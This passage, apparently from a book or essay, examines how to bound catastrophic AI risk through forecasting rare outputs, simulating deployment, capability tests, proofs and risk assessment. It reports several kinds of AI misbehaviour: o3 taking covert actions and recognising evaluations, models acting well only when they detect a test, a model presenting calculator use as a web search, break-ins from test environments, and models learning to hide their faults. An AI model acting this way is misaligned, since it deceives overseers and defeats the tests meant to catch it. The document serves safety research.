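The silence fits at least three cases equally well: there are no other civilisations, civilisations built safe AI and never spread, or AI destroyed its makers and never spread. The table compares these with a fourth case, in which each AI has a 30% chance of spreading where we would see it. All four cases start with the same probability.

| What is out there | Chance of a silent sky | Probability before looking | Probability after seeing silence |
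|---|---|---|---|
| No other civilisations | 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Ten civilisations with safe AI, all staying at home | 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Ten civilisations destroyed by AI that stayed put | 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Ten civilisations whose AI may spread visibly | 2.8% | 25% | 0.9% |

Looking at the sky nearly eliminates the fourth case. It leaves the odds between safe and destructive AI exactly where they were.

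A silent sky could be evidence for safe AI or for destructive AI if one spread visibly more often than the other. Suppose a destructive AI has a 30% chance of spreading visibly and a civilisation with safe AI has a 10% chance. With ten civilisations, the chance of silence is 2.8% if every AI is destructive and 35% if every AI is safe, so silence favours safe AI by about 12 to 1. Swapping the two percentages makes silence favour destructive AI by the same ratio. Both assumptions are defensible, because an AI that had killed its makers might seek unlimited resources, while makers who had survived might want to settle other worlds. Even if astronomers found machines dismantling a distant galaxy, they might not be able to tell whether the makers were still alive.

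In *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter That Makes Advanced Technical Civilisations Rare in the Universe?* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI typically destroys civilisations before they can settle permanently on other planets, so they last less than 200 years after becoming technologically advanced. If a new civilisation appeared in our galaxy every century and lasted 200 years, only about two would exist at any time, and radio searches could easily miss both.

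This would explain why we see no other civilisations, but not why we see none of the AIs that destroyed them. An AI capable of destroying a civilisation might well be capable of space travel, so it would also have to break down or choose to stay at home. The destruction would also have to be almost universal. If a million civilisations had reached this stage and one in a thousand had survived and spread, a thousand would be spreading. And if Sandberg, Drexler and Ord are right that we may well be alone, we don't need AI to explain why we see no one else.

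## Can testing or proof supply a ceiling that nature does not?

AI developers have one advantage over the physicists who assessed collider risk, who had to rely on collisions that had already occurred in nature. Before releasing a model, a developer can run it as often as the budget allows, choose the situations, switch off the safeguards and read every answer. Perhaps developers can use such tests to run the relevant trials that haven't occurred in nature.

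Counting bad answers is not enough, because a thousand clean tests set no useful ceiling on the risk from a model that will answer a billion questions a day. Developers therefore need to learn more from each test than whether the model passed.

### Forecasting rare answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and knowing this difference helps considerably in predicting what will happen over larger numbers of queries.

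The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p for every query in a small test set. It then converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. The forecast needs only the highest scores, because most of the danger comes from the few worst queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores thin out in a regular way. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

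ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They extend it to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for the worst query in 10,000, and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer would therefore have good reason to expect harmful answers before seeing any.

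To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and put them to Claude models from 2024. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were that close. At most, the forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set.

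That is impressive for behaviour nobody has yet observed, but the average error over all combinations was a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so they were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were also too low 34% of the time, whereas a ceiling should rarely be too low, and the chance that it is should be stated.

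The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. But attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues left that problem to later work.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Earlier research had a narrower aim. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a small model produce one particular word or word fragment, at probabilities too low for ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continue that work for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their technique splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine stages, each with a one in ten chance once the previous stage has happened, and a few hundred samples are enough to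 estimate the chance of each stage. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers, while large models have dozens. They think a rival technique may suit an auditor of catastrophic risks better, because it tended to overestimate the lowest probabilities.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed to measure an elicitation probability when the harmful answer could take many forms. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sample harmful answers from that, and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer is counted as a thousandth of a harmful answer. They could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually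 contain no harmful answer.

Their results also give a reason to distrust clean test scores. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It complied with 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Small changes of wording also made a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance to 19%. A forecast based on one set of phrasings could therefore be badly wrong for another.

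In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe the field as still in its infancy. They demonstrate their methods by estimating how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something difficult to read.

### Rehearsing a release

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach with its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. Their forecast for the new model was the rate of bad behaviour in these replacements. After the release, they compared the forecast with the rate in real conversations.

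According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the categories where a comparison was possible, when a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The company's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

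The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, per 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35. Williams and colleagues also found that, overall, the simulation did no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. That assumption works well when little changes between models, but it would fail badly if the new model crossed a capability threshold.

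The simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times daily. The simulation therefore helps with common faults but is almost useless for a catastrophe that needs to happen only once.

OpenAI can forecast a rate only for behaviour it has already defined, but it also searches the simulated answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that this search would have caught calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. A search can still miss things, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to bound the chance that the next session contains a type of failure that no earlier session did. Such estimates use the number of types seen exactly once as an indication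 of how many remain unseen. If six types of failure have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new type is roughly 6/3,000, or 0.2%. Testing can therefore tell us something about unknown dangers, but this method bounds only how often new types appear, not how bad they are, and it covers only sessions like those already sampled.

### When a model can't do it

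A model that can't help build a biological weapon won't do so even in a billion conversations, whatever its users ask and whatever aims it has, because the chance in each conversation is zero. Developers therefore prefer to argue, where they can, that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe.

This inability argument comes closest to the cosmic-ray argument, because testers can make it easier for the model to do harm than it would be in real use. They can remove its safeguards, give it expert help and let it attack a network that nobody is defending. A model that fails with these advantages should also fail without them. A well-designed test of a new model can therefore meet the condition of equal or greater strength, which experience with past models can't.

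An AI that fails a test may still be able to do the task, though. Ten failed attempts only put the chance of success below 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that developers have reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with thirty attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These results count different kinds of trial, so the rule of three can't treat them as equivalent. A "0%" reported without the number of attempts might also have been rounded.

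Testing a dangerous task in stages can reduce the number of runs needed to show that a model is unlikely to complete it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that limit the chance of an agent completing a task with many steps. Suppose an attack has three stages, and testers run a model 100 times from the start of each, having completed any earlier stages for it. If the model fails every run, testers can be 95% confident that its chance of passing is below about 4% at all three stages. Its chance of completing the whole attack is then below 0.04³, or about one in 15,000. Establishing the same limit by testing only the whole attack would take about 46,000 runs without a success. The calculation assumes that the model can't find a route that avoids the stages, and that the testers' starting points are at least as favourable as any it would reach by itself.

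Even a sound inability argument holds only for a time. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, a research organisation, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to what they could do. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), who recount the exercise in *Dark Speculation*, ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the models. By June 2026, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company still concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold does not cover known weapons, which can also kill a great many people.

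For cyberattacks, the argument went out of date faster. An argument made in February 2026 that OpenAI's models were below Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for dangerous abilities, would have been out of date within seven months. That February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the lower threshold, in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch. In August it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had.

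An argument can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because better supporting software can make the model more capable, as it did for Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Results from a test with poor tools may reflect the limits of the tools rather than those of the model.

Once a model has the ability, its developer has to rely on safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gives only selected testers access to the model's full abilities. The risk then depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards, which is again their success rate multiplied by the number of attempts.

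Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to declaring a model safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes during testing is only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to build in safety throughout development too, for example by changing what a model learns in training so that it lacks dangerous knowledge. This would make an inability claim easier to trust, since the developer could explain why the model fails at dangerous tasks instead of only reporting that it does.

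### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model's ability work only if it tries, and tests of its behaviour only if it acts as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine both kinds of test. Physics has no equivalent problem, because a proton behaves the same whether or not a physicist is watching.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In tests unlike the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this possibility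 and more when they made it less aware, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate q in the others, the measured rate is

(1 − r)q

If a model recognises half its tests and never misbehaves in those, a measured rate of 0.4% means a rate of 0.8% in situations it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 97% of its tests, that rate is 13%, the same as before the training. Real models are less consistent than this, but the measured rate alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

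Newer models can be very good at spotting tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can spot tests when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted, or behave differently when it does. But if a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 99% of them, only 100 of 10,000 clean tests would be informative, and the ceiling would rise from 0.03% to 3%.

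OpenAI's simulated conversations mostly avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, nearly the same share as for real conversations. Coding sessions are harder to simulate convincingly because the agents use outside tools that the simulation has to imitate. When another model with access to the original files and records simulated the tools, an automated judge could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

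But the most realistic tests copy ordinary use, which offers few opportunities to cause a catastrophe. To find out whether a model would seize control of a power grid, testers have to invent one, and the model may detect that it is fake. So the tests most relevant to catastrophe tend to be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

Developers could try to predict misbehaviour before training a model, when it can't yet react to a test. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) makes such predictions from the training data, with help from the results of weaker models trained on the same data. The best forecasting system did significantly better than chance, but today's frontier models did poorly without extra help. The paper also warns that repeatedly training a model against the tests it has failed may teach it to hide its faults. Its test results could then improve and make the developer more confident,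 even though the model had become worse.

### What a proof would prove

A mathematical proof would not depend on how a model behaves when it detects signs that it is being observed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each combines a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could produce a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability.

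Engineers already use proofs to rule out some failures in simple machines. A verifier can prove that a lift's control program never opens the doors between floors, provided that the motor and sensors work as the engineers described. If a cable snaps, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the lift no longer matches that description.

For AI catastrophe, the description would have to cover much more. A specification such as "cause no pandemic" involves biology, laboratories and how people respond to what the system tells them. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a model that includes every effect relevant to the specification and overestimates the danger where it has to simplify. Giddings and Mangano did something similar with their worst-case black holes, but they could rely on well-tested physics. Nobody has equations that give an upper limit on how fast an AI system could persuade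 people or discover a weapon.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues deal with uncertainty about the world model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Instead of trusting one description of the world, they keep many and update the probability of each as evidence arrives. Their bound relies on the fact that evidence rarely turns strongly against the truth. For any small δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that, however much evidence arrives,

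P(truth | evidence) ≥ δ × P(truth)

where P(truth) is the probability that the correct description had at the start. The system can therefore set aside every description whose probability has fallen below the right-hand side. For each proposed action, it takes the highest risk of harm predicted by any remaining description, and refuses the action if that is too high.

Suppose the correct description started with a probability of 1% and δ is 5%, so the cut-off is 0.05%. If no description above the cut-off gives an action more than a one in 10,000 chance of harm, then with 95% confidence the true chance is no higher than that. This is a proper ceiling, and it doesn't require knowing which description is correct.

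It is hard to get a ceiling low enough for catastrophic risks. A 5% chance that the bound fails is far too high if failure could mean extinction. Reducing that chance, δ, to one in a million lowers the cut-off to one in a hundred million, so the system must consider almost any alarming description that the evidence hasn't completely refuted. If one of them predicts disaster whatever the system does, the system has to refuse every action. Nobody knows the starting probability of the correct description either, and if that description was never on the list, the bound doesn't apply. Calculating these probabilities for realistic descriptions of the world is far beyond current methods.

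Even if proofs can't cover the whole world, they could still be useful for smaller jobs. A proof that a test environment has no connection to the internet would be valuable, given the break-ins of 2026. But a proof about the environment as designed would not have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic found, which came from a mistake in setting up the environment. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed safety arguments also applies to proofs, since an error in the world model can be far more likely than the disaster the proof rules out.

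*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for systems too complicated to prove anything about. These always leave some chance that the true failure rate is above the certified limit, and the one it uses is also very cautious. With 10,000 tests, no failures and 95% confidence, its formula limits the failure rate to about 1.2%:

√(ln 20 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.012

The rule of three gives 0.03% from the same tests. The paper acknowledges that regulators who used the looser formula might reject systems that are safe enough.

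### Putting numbers on disasters nobody has seen

When engineers can neither test nor prove that a nuclear power station is safe, they can use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could melt the core and multiply the probabilities of the events in each sequence. If a pump fails one time in a hundred, its backup fails in one in a hundred of those cases, and the operators then miss the problem one time in ten, the sequence has a probability of one in 100,000. Most of these figures come from records of pumps and operators, so engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown even if none has happened.

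Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted the method for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors work through a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines their estimates into a report card. If two assessors reach very different totals, these records make it easier to find the step where they disagree.

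However, the steps have no failure records like those for pumps. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and the system might discover new ways to fail. Assessors therefore choose a range for each probability, typically an order of magnitude wide, instead of calculating an exact figure. The uncertainty multiplies along the sequence, so if each of four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

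Carpenter and colleagues borrow from insurance instead. American law already requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one official example, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a named street corner at 11 in the morning. Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write equally detailed AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. In the simplest version of their model, disasters happen at random at a steady rate, and

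expected yearly loss = disasters per year × average loss per disaster

A disaster with a one in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of a trillion dollars adds a billion dollars a year to the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues hope that working through the details will restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague story can seem likely until somebody has to explain how each part would happen. The one in 1,000 is still the underwriters' judgement, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected loss from that disaster is wrong by the same factor.

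Their main concern is disasters that nobody has thought of. Doctors testing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it, whereas nobody can list all the ways in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Writing more scenarios lengthens the list but never shows that it is complete. Even if every estimate on the list were correct, the total would be only a lower limit on the risk. By contrast, the bound from 200,000 years of human survival covered every natural hazard, whether or not anybody had thought of it.

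*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines possible paths to extinction without estimating its probability. It treats each step, from the first failure to the loss of any chance of recovery, as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that path, but the overall risk also depends on the other paths and on weaknesses they share. A government can use this kind of analysis to decide which safeguard to build first, even when nobody can say how likely the disaster is.
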